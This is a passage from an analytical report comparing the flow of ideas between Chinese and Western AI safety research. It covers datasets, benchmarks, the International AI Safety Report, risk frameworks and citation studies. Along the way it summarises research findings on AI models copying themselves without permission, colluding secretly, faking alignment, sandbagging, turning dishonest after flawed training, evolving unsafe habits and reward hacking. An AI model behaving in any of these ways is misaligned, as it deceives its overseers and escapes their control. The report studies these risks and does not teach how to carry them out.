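The BeaverTails licence lets anyone share and adapt the dataset with credit, but not for commercial purposes, so it helps researchers more than companies. This could be why IBM and ServiceNow, which sell software to businesses, tested on the data without training on it, while the projects that trained on it came from research groups. Neither company gives this reason, but ServiceNow does complain that many guard models rely on datasets with restrictive licences, which limits their use in research and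 business.

Once several developers have reported scores on a dataset, developers of new guard models have a reason to use it too, so that readers can compare their results with those of older models. All five papers test on both Peking University datasets, and four also use HarmBench, another common test set. BeaverTails could therefore remain in use out of habit, even if researchers starting afresh would choose something else.

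### What the test scores can and cannot establish

F1 scores on BeaverTails are less impressive than they look. In IBM's sample, 1,733 of the 3,021 pairs are harmful, so a filter that flagged every answer would have 100% recall, 57% precision and an F1 score of 0.73. IBM's best model scored 0.776. Meta's Llama Guard 3 scored 0.677, lower than a filter that flags everything, although it gave a harmful answer a higher risk score than a harmless one about 83% of the time.

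The same model's score also varies from one paper to another:

| Tests of Llama Guard 3 (8B) | F1 on BeaverTails | F1 on PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Padhi and colleagues | 0.677 | 0.705 |
| *AprielGuard* | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| Fatehkia and colleagues, FanarGuard | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| Jiang and colleagues | 0.839 | Not reported |

Part of the variation probably comes from which examples each team chose. IBM's PKU-SafeRLHF sample has equal numbers of safe and harmful answers, and a sample with more harmful ones would tend to produce higher F1 scores. How each team prompted the model may matter too. A score of 0.84 in one paper is therefore not necessarily better than 0.78 in another, even when both come from the same dataset.

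Label errors also limit the scores. IBM's sample is exactly a tenth the size of the first BeaverTails release, so it is probably that release's test portion, in which only one person judged each pair. In the second release, two annotators gave the same safety label about 82% of the time. If their mistakes were independent and equally common for safe and harmful answers, about one label in ten would be wrong. A perfect filter would then score only about 0.91 on IBM's sample, and small differences between good filters would mean little. The annotators agreed on only 62% of helpfulness rankings and 61% of harmlessness rankings.

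The answers are also dated. Alpaca-7B wrote the answers in the first release, in 2023, averaging 61 words each, while companies now deploy AI agents that carry out long tasks with external software. ServiceNow built a separate test from such tasks, and filters that did well on the public datasets often did poorly on it. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.3 scored 0.87 on the public datasets but 0.43 on ServiceNow's test, and the looser setting of Qwen3Guard fell from 0.89 to 0.10. AprielGuard fell only from 0.88 to 0.86, but it had the advantage of training on examples of agents at work, and its own developers wrote the test.

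Ji and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the 14 categories overlap, that animal abuse and child abuse have few examples, and that the annotators came from similar cultural backgrounds. The manual contains rules that many Western developers would question. Its category for violence and incitement includes encouraging users to take part in demonstrations, alongside arson and street shootings. It also treats strong opinions on political questions as unsafe, including opinions on the Chinese government or the American president.

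A filter trained on these labels might flag an answer that encourages someone to join a peaceful march. How often this would happen depends on how many such answers the dataset contains, which Ji and colleagues do not report. FanarGuard's developers reduced the risk by rescoring the conversations. Jiang and colleagues' model lets developers write a rule that permits such answers. However, the model was still trained on the original labels, and Jiang and colleagues found that it follows new rules imperfectly.

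## Chinese work in Western model release documents and international safety reports

IBM and ServiceNow name BeaverTails, a Chinese safety dataset, in papers about guard models. Companies that release general-purpose models usually publish a system card or model card describing the model's capabilities, the tests they ran and the risks they found. Regulators and customers read these documents, so a Chinese benchmark that appeared in one could influence their decisions about the model. But developers seldom report results on open safety datasets from any country, so the absence of Chinese ones is weak evidence that developers overlook Chinese work in particular.

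### Open datasets in 29 model releases

*SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) collected 144 open text datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models, published between June 2018 and December 2024. The researchers then took the top 50 models on 25 July 2024 from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. These models came from 29 releases, because companies often release several versions of a model together. For each release, the researchers checked the technical report, blog post or model card for safety results.

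Sixteen of the 29 releases included numerical safety results. Thirteen had results on at least one open safety dataset, and eleven had results from tests that the company had not disclosed. Three (Meta's Llama 3, Microsoft's Phi 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2) had results only from undisclosed tests.

The developers used 14 different open datasets in all, and six of these appeared in only one release. Some of the 144 datasets came out after July 2024, but even at the end of 2023 there were 85 to choose from. Five were the most popular:

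| Dataset | What it tests | Main institutions | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Repeating common falsehoods | Oxford, OpenAI | 8 |
| BBQ | Social bias in answers | New York University | 6 |
| Anthropic's red-teaming conversations | Responses to people trying to provoke harmful answers | Anthropic | 3 |
| ToxiGen | Toxic text | MIT, Microsoft | 3 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | Toxic text | University of Washington, Allen Institute for AI | 3 |

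All five come from American or British institutions. Röttger and colleagues do not break the 14 datasets down by country, so one of the less popular ones may be Chinese. It would not be surprising if none were, because if one open dataset in ten came from China and companies had picked 14 at random, there would be a 23% chance of picking no Chinese ones.

Chinese institutions contributed to fairly few of these datasets. Tsinghua and the Chinese University of Hong Kong each had authors on four of the 144, compared with 15 each for Stanford and the Allen Institute for AI. Alibaba also had authors on four, ranking fifth among companies. Of the 144 datasets, 113 are only in English and ten are only in Chinese, which makes those ten of little use to a developer that reports results in English.

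The best-known Chinese datasets were also at a disadvantage because developers preferred older tests. The five most popular datasets date from 2020 or 2022, although 102 of the 144 appeared in 2023 or 2024. BeaverTails came out in 2023 and SALAD-Bench in 2024. American datasets from those years had the same disadvantage.

Chinese developers were no more likely to promote Chinese datasets. Alibaba reported only its own undisclosed tests for Qwen 2, and 01.AI did not mention safety when it released Yi-Large.

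The researchers also examined nine popular collections of tests that outsiders use to compare models, including Stanford's HELM. The collections used 26 open safety datasets, 17 of which appeared in only one collection. Six appeared in three or more, and none of these comes from a Chinese institution.

### Benchmarks reported for models from 2025

Stanford HAI made a similar comparison for seven popular models released in 2025. It checked whether their developers had reported results on nine benchmarks of general ability and nine of responsible AI.

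| Model | General benchmarks reported (of 9) | Responsible AI benchmarks reported (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 | 8 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3 | 0 |
| Mistral 3 Large | 3 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0 | 0 |

The developers therefore filled 36 of the 63 places for general benchmarks but 5 of the 63 for responsible AI. The responsible AI list includes BBQ, HarmBench, Cybench (a test of hacking ability) and WMDP (a test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons).

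All nine responsible AI benchmarks in the table come from American institutions, so a SALAD-Bench score from OpenAI or Google would not have appeared there. The table is better evidence of how little developers use shared safety tests in general. Google reported none of the nine for Gemini 3, and DeepSeek reported none either, but this does not show that either company ignores American safety research.

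### Why absence from a system card is weak evidence

The figures for the 29 earlier releases allow a rough estimate of how often a search of system cards would find nothing. Those releases used datasets 35 to 38 times in total, counting each dataset once per release. With 85 to 144 datasets available, a given dataset had about a 1% chance of appearing in a given release.

If Chinese groups had published ten datasets of average popularity, a search of three system cards would find none of them about three-quarters of the time, even if developers ignored nationality. A few datasets account for most of the uses, so the chance of finding a typical one is even lower.

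Companies also do much of their safety testing in private. Stanford HAI notes that leading laboratories run internal evaluations and hire or assign people to attack their models, but rarely disclose the results in a form outsiders can compare. They have good reason to keep the test questions secret, since a model may have seen a public benchmark's questions and answers during training. An internal test could still borrow from Chinese work, as ServiceNow borrowed SALAD-Bench's list of harms, and the system card might not mention it.

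Röttger and colleagues found that 34 of the 59 safety datasets they reviewed from 2024 took some or all of their material from older datasets, compared with 10 of the 43 from 2023. A company that reports a score on a dataset with reused material may be using Chinese questions without naming their source.

Licences may keep other datasets out, since 15 of the 144 forbid commercial use, as BeaverTails does.

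Use in training is even harder to detect. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on how much they disclose about their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was one of the largest gaps in disclosure. A developer could have trained a chatbot on Chinese preference data without outsiders learning of it.

A Chinese benchmark in a system card would be much stronger evidence, because the developers would have chosen it over dozens of alternatives. Neither of these two reviews covers a model from 2026, and neither was a search for Chinese work.

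### Chinese contributors to the International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* summarises research on advanced AI for governments. It grew out of the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in 2023, and the British government publishes it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second edition, with help from more than 100 experts.

China was one of more than 30 countries and international organisations that nominated members of the advisory panel. The report's recommended citation lists Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, apparently as a member of that panel. Two of the 24 senior advisers, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, work at Tsinghua. In the 24-person writing group, only Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI is from an organisation in China.

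The panel and the senior advisers commented on drafts, but the writers decided what to include. The two lead writers, three chapter leads and four core writers all work independently or at institutions in Europe and North America. The eighteen companies that also reviewed the report include LG and Naver from South Korea and G42 from the United Arab Emirates, but none of the leading Chinese developers.

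### Chinese work in the report's references

The first 585 references cover the background chapter and the risks from malicious use, as far as biological weapons. At least six appear to be Chinese-led works related to safety. The list gives no affiliations, so the institutions below are tentative. It numbers works in order of first citation, so the neighbouring references indicate roughly what kind of claim each work supports.

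| Work | Probable lead institution | Topic of neighbouring references |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of agents built on language models | Fudan University | AI agents |
| Survey of false statements by language models | Soochow University, Tencent | Errors and unreliable answers |
| Paper on AI-assisted social engineering | Shanghai AI Laboratory | Manipulation |
| CipherBank, a test of code-breaking | Shanghai AI Laboratory | Tests of hacking ability |
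| Study of attacks that plant false information in the sources a model consults | Xi'an Jiaotong University | Attacks on AI systems |
| Survey of backdoors, which make a model misbehave when it meets a hidden trigger | Tsinghua University | Tampering with models |

Three of the six papers are surveys, and the one on agents is only partly about safety. Writers often cite a survey to direct readers to an area of research, which is closer to a passing mention than to reliance on a particular result. CipherBank and the study of planted information are more likely to support a specific statement about what models can do or how attackers can mislead them.

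The report cites Chinese models more prominently than Chinese safety research. Five of its first twelve references are technical reports on Chinese models: GLM-4.5, Hunyuan-Large, Kimi K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.2. It cites them because the models are among the most capable available.

The count depends on which works are considered Chinese. Including Hong Kong adds at least two works, both from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. One surveys false statements by language models, and the other tests how well models solve hacking puzzles. Counting every paper with an author in China would add others, such as papers led from Singapore with Chinese co-authors.

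The six also come from less than half of the reference list. The count stops at biological weapons, before the chapters on loss of control and technical safeguards, where Chinese research on training models to be safe is most likely to appear. It may therefore understate Chinese influence.

Bengio and colleagues limited the 2026 edition of the report to risks from the most capable models, while the previous edition also covered bias, privacy and copyright. The narrower scope would also leave little room for many of the Chinese papers in ETO's broad count, however good they were.

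### How Western readers received the Shanghai risk assessment

In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory published an assessment of about 20 Chinese and Western models, roughly 100 pages long. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes a widely read newsletter on AI research. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 422*, summarised the laboratory's main findings:

| Risk | Finding |
|---|---|
| Hacking | No model completed a whole attack from start to finish |
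| Biology | The leading models outperformed human experts at finding errors in laboratory instructions |
| Chemistry | Most models complied with openly harmful requests |
| Persuasion | More capable models had lower safety scores, in a study that included about 9,000 people |
| Hiding their aims during training | Most models did not do this |
| Copying themselves without permission | Alibaba's Qwen models posed the greatest risk |
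| Secret cooperation between agents | There was a little, mostly from DeepSeek-R1-0528 |

These results cover models from mid-2025 or earlier, and later models are much better at hacking. The last two findings make the assessment more credible. A Chinese state-backed laboratory found that models from two Chinese companies performed worst, which it would have had little reason to report if it wanted to make Chinese AI look safe.

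Clark found the assessment strikingly familiar, with "almost a 1:1 overlap" between its list of risks and those in the documents that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish with new models. The laboratory had adapted one of its experiments from work by Anthropic and the American non-profit Redwood Research. Clark called the agreement reassuring, given the tensions between China and the United States, but noticed that the Shanghai team left out a test that many Chinese companies run, which checks whether their models follow Communist Party doctrine.

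Clark also criticised two of the experiments. One was supposed to measure whether models lie under pressure, but Clark thought it mostly measured their tendency to agree with the user. The other looked for models that deliberately underperform in tests, but Clark thought it mainly measured how well they follow instructions. Criticism this specific requires closer reading than most citations do. Clark left both sets of results out of the summary but took the others seriously enough to report them in detail.

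But this is one reader's opinion in a personal newsletter, and Clark did not say that Anthropic had changed any of its tests because of the assessment. The familiarity he welcomed may even make adoption less likely, because a company that already tests for the same risks gains little by switching to someone else's version. Western laboratories may find the assessment more useful as an independent check on their findings, or as a sign that Chinese researchers share their concerns.

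Clark (2026) responded in much the same way to a second Chinese project, ForesightSafety Bench, in *Import AI 446*. The Chinese Academy of Sciences built it with two Beijing institutes that specialise in AI safety. It divides risks into 94 types, from problems in schools and hospitals to loss of human control over AI. Clark was surprised that it covered several concerns usually associated with Western laboratories, such as models that pretend to share their developers' aims or try to gain power.

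Anthropic's Claude models led the benchmark's overall ranking and most of its categories, and Clark has an obvious interest in that result. Clark again mainly concluded that researchers in the two countries face the same problems and are building similar tools to measure them.

*Nathan Goes to China*, from the podcast Cognitive Revolution, uses Chinese results as evidence about which companies' models are safer. It cites a public website on which Concordia AI compares the capability and safety of 47 models across hacking, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control. It also cites research by Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, an American non-profit, on how easily people can get past models' safeguards. Both rank OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as the safest, followed by Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, and then Chinese models. Gleave's research supports Concordia's ranking of the companies, but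 it does not confirm Concordia's separate scores for risks such as loss of control, because it concerns how well models resist manipulation by users.

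## What Chinese safety research takes from Western work

Chinese safety researchers take many of their concepts, the structure of their risk thresholds and some of their tests from American and British work. Chinese papers at NeurIPS also cited American work far more than American papers cited Chinese work. The documents below mostly concern very advanced AI, on which Western researchers published first, so they probably rely more on Western work than a typical Chinese paper on robustness or bias does.

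### Huang and Gao's article on general AI

In *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) examined the dangers of AI that could do every kind of intellectual task. Two of the seven researchers, Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen, served on a committee that advises the Chinese government on AI strategy. The paper is in Chinese, and a consulting project of the Chinese Academy of Engineering funded it.

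Their discussion of how to control an AI more intelligent than people comes largely from *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. They use Bostrom's term "treacherous turn" for the point at which an AI that obeyed people while it was weak might stop doing so. They also adopt four ways of giving an AI safe motives:

- Direct specification means writing down rules or goals. The article's example of the difficulty is an AI told to make people smile, which could do so by stimulating their facial muscles.
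- Domesticity means shaping the AI's motives so that it limits its own ambitions.
- Augmentation means starting with an agent whose motives are already acceptable and making it more intelligent, although its motives may not survive the change.
- Indirect normativity means giving the AI a procedure for working out the right standards, instead of the standards themselves.

Of the article's 23 references, 14 are to Chinese authors or institutions, a home reference rate of 61%. This count misses most of the Western influence, because Bostrom's book counts once even though the researchers cite it five times and base much of two subsections on it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential American paper from 2016, also counts once, but it supports only one sentence, which says that OpenAI had analysed possible problems with AI. Many of the Chinese references concern other matters, such as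 whether general AI is possible.

The researchers' own proposals, which they did not test, reflect their background in engineering. They suggest giving an AI one network for its values and another for its actions, and placing explicit rules on the action network because the value network is too complex to restrict directly. They would monitor the AI with trusted computing, a security technology that checks whether software is behaving as expected, and interrupt the AI if it isn't. They also call for technical standards covering model design, training, data and safety.

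Chinese researchers borrowed from Western work deliberately. Liu, Zhang and colleagues wrote that China was behind the international frontier in this research and recommended studying foreign debates on policy for general AI.

### The Peking University survey

Two years later, *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the whole field of alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human intentions and values. Researchers at Peking University led the survey, with co-authors at Cambridge, Carnegie Mellon, the University of Southern California and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. If a paper were assigned to every author's country, the survey would count as British and American as well as Chinese.

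The survey's account of what can go wrong draws mainly on Western sources. It cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* for reward hacking, in which an AI scores well without doing what people wanted. It takes a list of dangerous capabilities from a 2023 paper led by Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind. Its example of goal misgeneralisation, in which a capable AI pursues the wrong goal in a new situation, also comes from earlier work. Researchers trained an agent on a video game with a coin at the end of each level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran to the end anyway.

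Ji and colleagues add their own ways of organising this material, including four objectives for alignment: robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality (RICE). They present these partly as an expansion of Anthropic's standard that an AI should be helpful, honest and harmless. The expansion matters in practice because a chatbot could meet Anthropic's standard in ordinary conversations and still fail under attack or resist correction. But Western researchers had studied robustness and controllability for years, so the new part is the grouping.

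The survey also describes alignment as a cycle. In forward alignment, developers train a system to meet a set of requirements. In backward alignment, developers and regulators test the system, watch how it behaves in use and revise the requirements for the next round of training.

This cycle replaces a popular Western distinction between outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment means that the task that designers set matches what they want, and inner alignment means that the trained system pursues that task. In the coin example, the designers had rewarded the right thing, so inner alignment failed. Ji and colleagues object that people understand the distinction in different ways and that it can create unnecessary problems. They cite Western critics for both objections and acknowledge that two of their four research areas roughly correspond to outer and inner alignment.

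*AI Safety in Generative AI Large Language Models* (2024), a later survey by other researchers, mentions the Peking scheme but does not reuse it. The survey reports that Ji and colleagues divided alignment problems into robustness, interpretability, control and ethics.

### The Shanghai framework and its tests

In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, a guide for developers of advanced models. It resembles the safety policies in which companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI promise stronger safeguards once a model reaches certain dangerous capabilities. The framework defines red lines (unacceptable outcomes) and yellow lines (early warnings).

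The accompanying technical report, Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which Clark summarised, uses these lines to sort models into three zones. Developers can release green-zone models with routine monitoring, while yellow-zone models need stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model is in the red zone, developers should suspend its development or release until they have reduced the risk. The laboratory placed none of the models it tested in the red zone.

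*Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), the paper whose approach guided the technical report, presents the yellow line as a way to complement and extend Anthropic's responsible scaling policies. Models below the line would need only basic testing, and those above it would need more rigorous checks.

The framework adds a method for deciding where a danger lies, based on the deployment environment, the source of the threat and the capability that makes the harm possible. For example, a model that can find the mistake in a failed virus experiment poses a small risk if a university gives supervised staff access, but the same model poses a much larger risk if a company offers it to anonymous users. Western companies also think about who might misuse a model, so the difference is partly one of emphasis.

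Many of the tests are American or British:

| Test or tool | Origin | Use in the Shanghai work |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | United States | Knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons |
| LAB-Bench | United States | Biology research skills |
| Cybench | United States | Hacking puzzles |
| Inspect | UK AI Security Institute | Software for running tests, especially of AI agents |
| OpenCompass | China | Software for running most tests of general ability |
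| PACEbench | China | Hacking in more realistic computer environments |

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes how the framework connects tests to thresholds. One of the framework's red lines is a model that makes harmful biological agents easier to acquire and spread, and the framework recommends WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench for measuring how close a model is to that line. The Chinese software OpenCompass also runs many foreign tests. Shanghai AI Laboratory used it to give models HumanEval, a programming test from OpenAI, and problems from an American school mathematics competition.

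Version 2.0 of the framework sets red lines for hacking, biological threats, manipulation and loss of control. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has nearly the same four categories, but adds chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons to the biological one. The similarity does not prove that one group copied the other, since the EU published its code in the same month as the first version of the framework and both groups could draw on earlier company policies. Zhang and colleagues see the resemblance as a sign that regulators and developers in different countries are converging.

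### Chinese work that extends or disputes Western results

The 2026 update of the Shanghai report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), goes further than its Western sources on several points, most clearly on emergent misalignment. In early 2025 a team that included the American non-profit Truthful AI found that training a model to write insecure code also made it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Liu, Yu and colleagues tested whether bad training data also makes models dishonest. They found that flawed examples in 1% to 5% of the data were enough to make models dishonest on other subjects.

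Reducing the share of flawed examples made models only slightly more honest, so developers who filter out most of the bad examples can't assume they have solved the problem. Liu, Yu and colleagues still consider filtering a necessary first step.

They also extended Western tests of hacking. They used Cybench's puzzles to judge how much a model could help a human attacker, but argued that judging whether a model could attack alone requires testing it on complete attacks in realistic conditions. They therefore added 17 scenarios to PACEbench, which now has 32 environments. On Cybench, models solved easy and moderately hard puzzles but failed at long plans and rarely recovered from a failed first attempt. Those models date from January 2026 or earlier, and newer ones are far better at hacking.

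Another experiment concerns agents that change in unsafe ways as they work, which Liu, Yu and colleagues call "misevolution". An agent might remember an unsafe shortcut because it succeeded once, or write a harmful tool and reuse it later. Reminding the agent to be safe gave only superficial protection.

Other Chinese teams have built on Western ideas for supervising AI that is more capable than people. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) describes two examples. Researchers at Alibaba combined debate between AI models with OpenAI's work on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They found that a debate between two strong models helped a weak model supervise better. A team from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the company Xiaohongshu asked people to judge critiques of an AI's answers, and then critiques of those critiques. People often found this easier than judging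 the answers directly, but the AI models struggled to critique their own work this way.

Chinese developers release many of their best models as open weights, files that anyone can download and modify, and safety policies written for closed models do not fit these well. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), from Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* to address this. They keep the red and yellow lines of the Shanghai framework, but point out that many of its rules depend on the developer being able to monitor users or withdraw a model. Since nobody can recall downloaded weights, they want developers to act at lower warning levels than they would for closed models. They also add a fourth consideration, society's ability to withstand misuse. They leave out loss of control because they found no substantial evidence that releasing weights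 makes it more likely.

Some Chinese scholars openly criticize Western proposals. In *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures*, Yang (2025) discusses Yoshua Bengio's "scientist AI", which would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. Yang writes that people often consider this idea overly idealistic, and thinks superalignment, the attempt to align AI more intelligent than people, is logically sounder.

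### How Chinese media cover Western safety essays

Western ideas also reach China through the technology press. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) reports on 61 mainland Chinese sources that discussed four Western essays. It counted articles and views, and recorded whether each source took a position on the essay and whether it mentioned US-China competition.

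| Essay | Subject | Chinese articles | Estimated total readership |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Adolescence of Technology", by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei | The main risks from powerful AI and how to defend against them | More than 20 | Over 1 million |
| "AI 2027", by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues | A race between the United States and China to superintelligence | More than 20 | Over 1 million |
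| "Situational Awareness", by Leopold Aschenbrenner | An American AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project | 13 | Hundreds of thousands |
| "Superintelligence Strategy", by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang | How states might deter each other from building superintelligence | 6 | Hundreds of thousands |

"Superintelligence Strategy" spread least. The study suggests this is because nuclear-style deterrence between the two countries is a more sensitive topic and interests technology readers less. "Situational Awareness" attracted a second wave of articles about a year after it appeared because Aschenbrenner's hedge fund had done well, so its total of 13 overstates Chinese interest in its argument.

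Of the 61 sources, 85% took no position on the essay they discussed. The study describes this as serious and sympathetic engagement, but a journalist with no opinion on the subject could equally write a neutral summary. Only 43% mentioned rivalry between the two countries, although it is a central theme of all four essays. Rivalry came up in 60% of the sources on "AI 2027" and 18% of those on Amodei's essay.

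Some writers removed criticism of China. A financial news site translated nearly all of Amodei's essay but left out the paragraph that singles out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. A recruitment firm's translation replaced the party's name with "large state entities". Chinese readers therefore often read the warning that people could lose control of AI without the political argument that accompanies it. The study attributes such changes mostly to individual writers and editors, because readers in China can open all four originals and some sources did discuss the passages about China.

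The study measured exposure more than influence. A person who read three articles counts as three views, and view counts don't show whether a researcher or official acted on what they read. The sample also contains only sources that discussed the essays, so it doesn't show how prominent AI safety is in Chinese media overall. Nobody seems to have similarly counted Chinese safety essays in the Western press.

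### From researchers and journalists to regulators

AI Frontiers suggests how this coverage could affect policy, based on research by Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI regulation. Academics, journalists and company researchers read foreign debates and pass the ideas they find useful to the people who draft rules. The evidence that academics play this part is fairly good. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains in a commentary on China's AI Safety Governance Framework that the country's internet regulator guided the framework's development and two bodies under the regulator published it. The framework's acknowledgements list leading research laboratories and influential technical organisations close to the government.

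People who work for the state also read foreign research directly. ChinAI, a newsletter of translations, covers a 2025 report on AI safety by four authors whose affiliations include the Ministry of Public Security and the industry ministry. The report cites a German study of ways to get past chatbots' safeguards, a list of software vulnerabilities from an international security project, and Stanford's AI Index.

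Chinese companies have also drawn on safety commitments made abroad. In December 2024, 17 of them signed safety commitments worded similarly to those developers had made at a summit in Seoul earlier that year, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes. According to Concordia AI, when a think tank under the industry ministry asked the signatories to report on their progress, it referred them to OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies. The Chinese commitments put less emphasis than the Seoul ones on defining thresholds for critical risks.

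Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Chinese universities, recommend that Chinese regulators require developers to adopt Western-style safety policies. They fit this idea into China's existing law on emergencies, which divides disaster response into four phases. Testing for dangerous capabilities and planning safeguards would belong to the first two phases, prevention and early warning.

Official concern about loss of control has grown. The 2025 update to the governance framework made preventing it a principle, and Concordia AI reported in September 2026 that the regulator had drawn attention to the risk again. Western essays may have contributed to this concern, but so may Chinese scientists, foreign governments or the behaviour of the models. The media's influence is the least certain, since officials can learn about Bostrom from advisers like Huang and Gao without reading a technology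 website.

### How the two directions compare

Chinese researchers have taken tests and data from Western work, including the Anthropic prompts in BeaverTails. They have also taken the terms they use to define the safety problem and the idea of thresholds that trigger safeguards. Western developers, by contrast, have mostly taken data from Chinese work, along with SALAD-Bench's list of harms.

Western work came first, which probably explains most of the borrowed vocabulary. When Huang and Gao's article appeared in 2021, *Superintelligence* was seven years old and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was five. A Chinese researcher who invented a new name for reward hacking would only have confused readers. Chinese researchers have had the same advantage where they published first. BeaverTails, for example, came out a year before the American dataset WildGuardMix.

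Language makes it easier for Chinese researchers to use Western work than the reverse. The 2021 article could draw on Bostrom in English, but most Western researchers could read the article only after someone had translated it. Language does not explain why Western laboratories rarely adopt the concepts in the Peking survey or the Shanghai reports, which are in English.

Quality is harder to judge from borrowing alone. Chinese teams may use Cybench because it is a good test, or because they want scores they can compare with those from American and British testers. It would be fairer to take a Chinese and a Western test of the same ability, published at about the same time, and see which one researchers in other countries choose.

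## Whether quality or subject matter explains the gap

The simplest explanation for the shortage of foreign citations is that researchers elsewhere find Chinese safety papers less useful. Nobody seems to have tested this for AI safety. The closest controlled test comes from chemistry, where American researchers were 28% less likely to cite Chinese papers than papers of similar measured quality from other countries. Differences in subject matter could also explain the gap, because some topics attract more citations, but those differences would have to be very large to account for all of it.

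### The argument from quality

Researchers want their work to succeed, so they have good reason to use the best methods and data they can find. If a team in Boston ignores a better defence against attacks on chatbots because it came from Hangzhou, a rival team that uses it will get ahead. Most AI papers are free to read online and many come with public code, so a paper that foreigners rarely cite is probably not much use to them. Western developers did adopt BeaverTails, a Chinese dataset, which suggests that they use Chinese work when it meets a need.

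The rapid growth of China's scientific workforce strengthens the argument. Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2025) note in *Who stands on the shoulders of Chinese (Scientific) Giants?* that the number of academic scientists in China grew about 2.5-fold in twenty years, and that many of them work at newer institutions that do less research. If these scientists mostly cite each other, China's citation counts can rise while the typical paper offers little to readers abroad. Deng and colleagues mention another study led by Qiu, in which China falls from second to fourth in influence in top journals when the ranking excludes domestic citations.

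If quality were the whole explanation, American researchers would cite a Chinese paper as often as an equally good paper from another foreign country on the same subject. Testing this requires a measure of quality that does not depend on American citations, because they are the outcome to be explained. It also requires a list of the American papers that could reasonably have cited each paper. Otherwise, a paper on a subject that few Americans study would look neglected.

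### The chemistry study

Qiu and colleagues chose chemistry partly because Chinese chemists are among the world's best. China had 19% of the world's most highly cited chemists in rankings from 2014 to 2018, second to the United States, which had 43%.

The researchers began with about 659,000 chemistry papers from 2000 to 2018, each by authors in a single country. They counted only citations from papers whose authors all worked in the United States, and compared Chinese papers with those from other non-US countries.

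| What the comparison adjusts for, besides the number of authors | Shortfall in American citations of Chinese papers |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 48% |
| Publication year | 34% |
| Publication year and journal | 24% |

Chinese papers were newer on average, which explains the drop from 48% to 34%. The journal is a rough guide to quality, because the best journals reject most of what they receive. Age and journal together account for half of the original shortfall. But papers in the same journal can differ greatly in quality, so the researchers also built a smaller, more closely matched sample.

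For this they identified the last authors with the most papers in the 31 most influential chemistry journals. In chemistry, the last author usually runs the laboratory. Excluding scientists working in the United States, the top 1% included 751 people, 156 of whom worked in China. These 751 scientists published 78,541 papers as heads of their own laboratories between 2000 and 2018.

The researchers then paired Chinese papers with papers from other countries that were alike in five respects:

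- journal
- publication year
- number of authors, in four groups
- year in which the last author received a doctorate
- citations from outside the United States, in six bands

Qiu and colleagues measured quality by citations from outside the United States. Chinese papers received 56% of their citations from China, the highest domestic share of any country, so counting all of these in full could have made the papers look better than they were. The researchers therefore reduced a country's domestic citation count where it was unusually high for the country's size. The matching left 6,905 Chinese papers and 9,287 comparison papers. The Chinese papers had about 18 adjusted citations each, only slightly fewer than the comparison papers.

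To find the American papers that might have cited them, the researchers used PubMed, an index of biomedical research that can list papers with similar titles, abstracts and keywords. They kept the later papers by authors at American institutions, an average of 11.7 for each matched paper. This gave 188,753 potential citations, and they estimated the probability that each one had actually happened:

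$$P(j\text{ cites }i)=\beta_0+\beta_1\,\text{China}_i+\beta_2X_{ij}+\text{other controls}$$

$\text{China}_i$ is 1 if the last author of paper $i$ works in China and 0 otherwise. $X_{ij}$ stands for other features of the two papers, such as the distance between their authors' cities or whether the authors had worked together. $\beta_1$ is therefore the difference in citation rate between Chinese papers and the rest after accounting for these features. It was −0.009, or 9 fewer citations for every 1,000 potential ones. On average, 32 in every 1,000 potential citations were made, so the gap was 28% of the average rate.

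The 24% and 28% figures come from different samples, so the rise does not mean that the gap widened when the researchers controlled for quality more carefully. The 24% covers all chemistry papers and all American citations, while the 28% covers elite scientists and only the American papers on PubMed's lists. Those lists contained 14% of the American papers that had cited the matched sample. Qiu and colleagues prefer this narrow set because it leaves out many citations that authors add for show or to please a reviewer. It probably also leaves out real uses, such as a biologist borrowing a technique from a chemist.

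### Other explanations for the discount in chemistry

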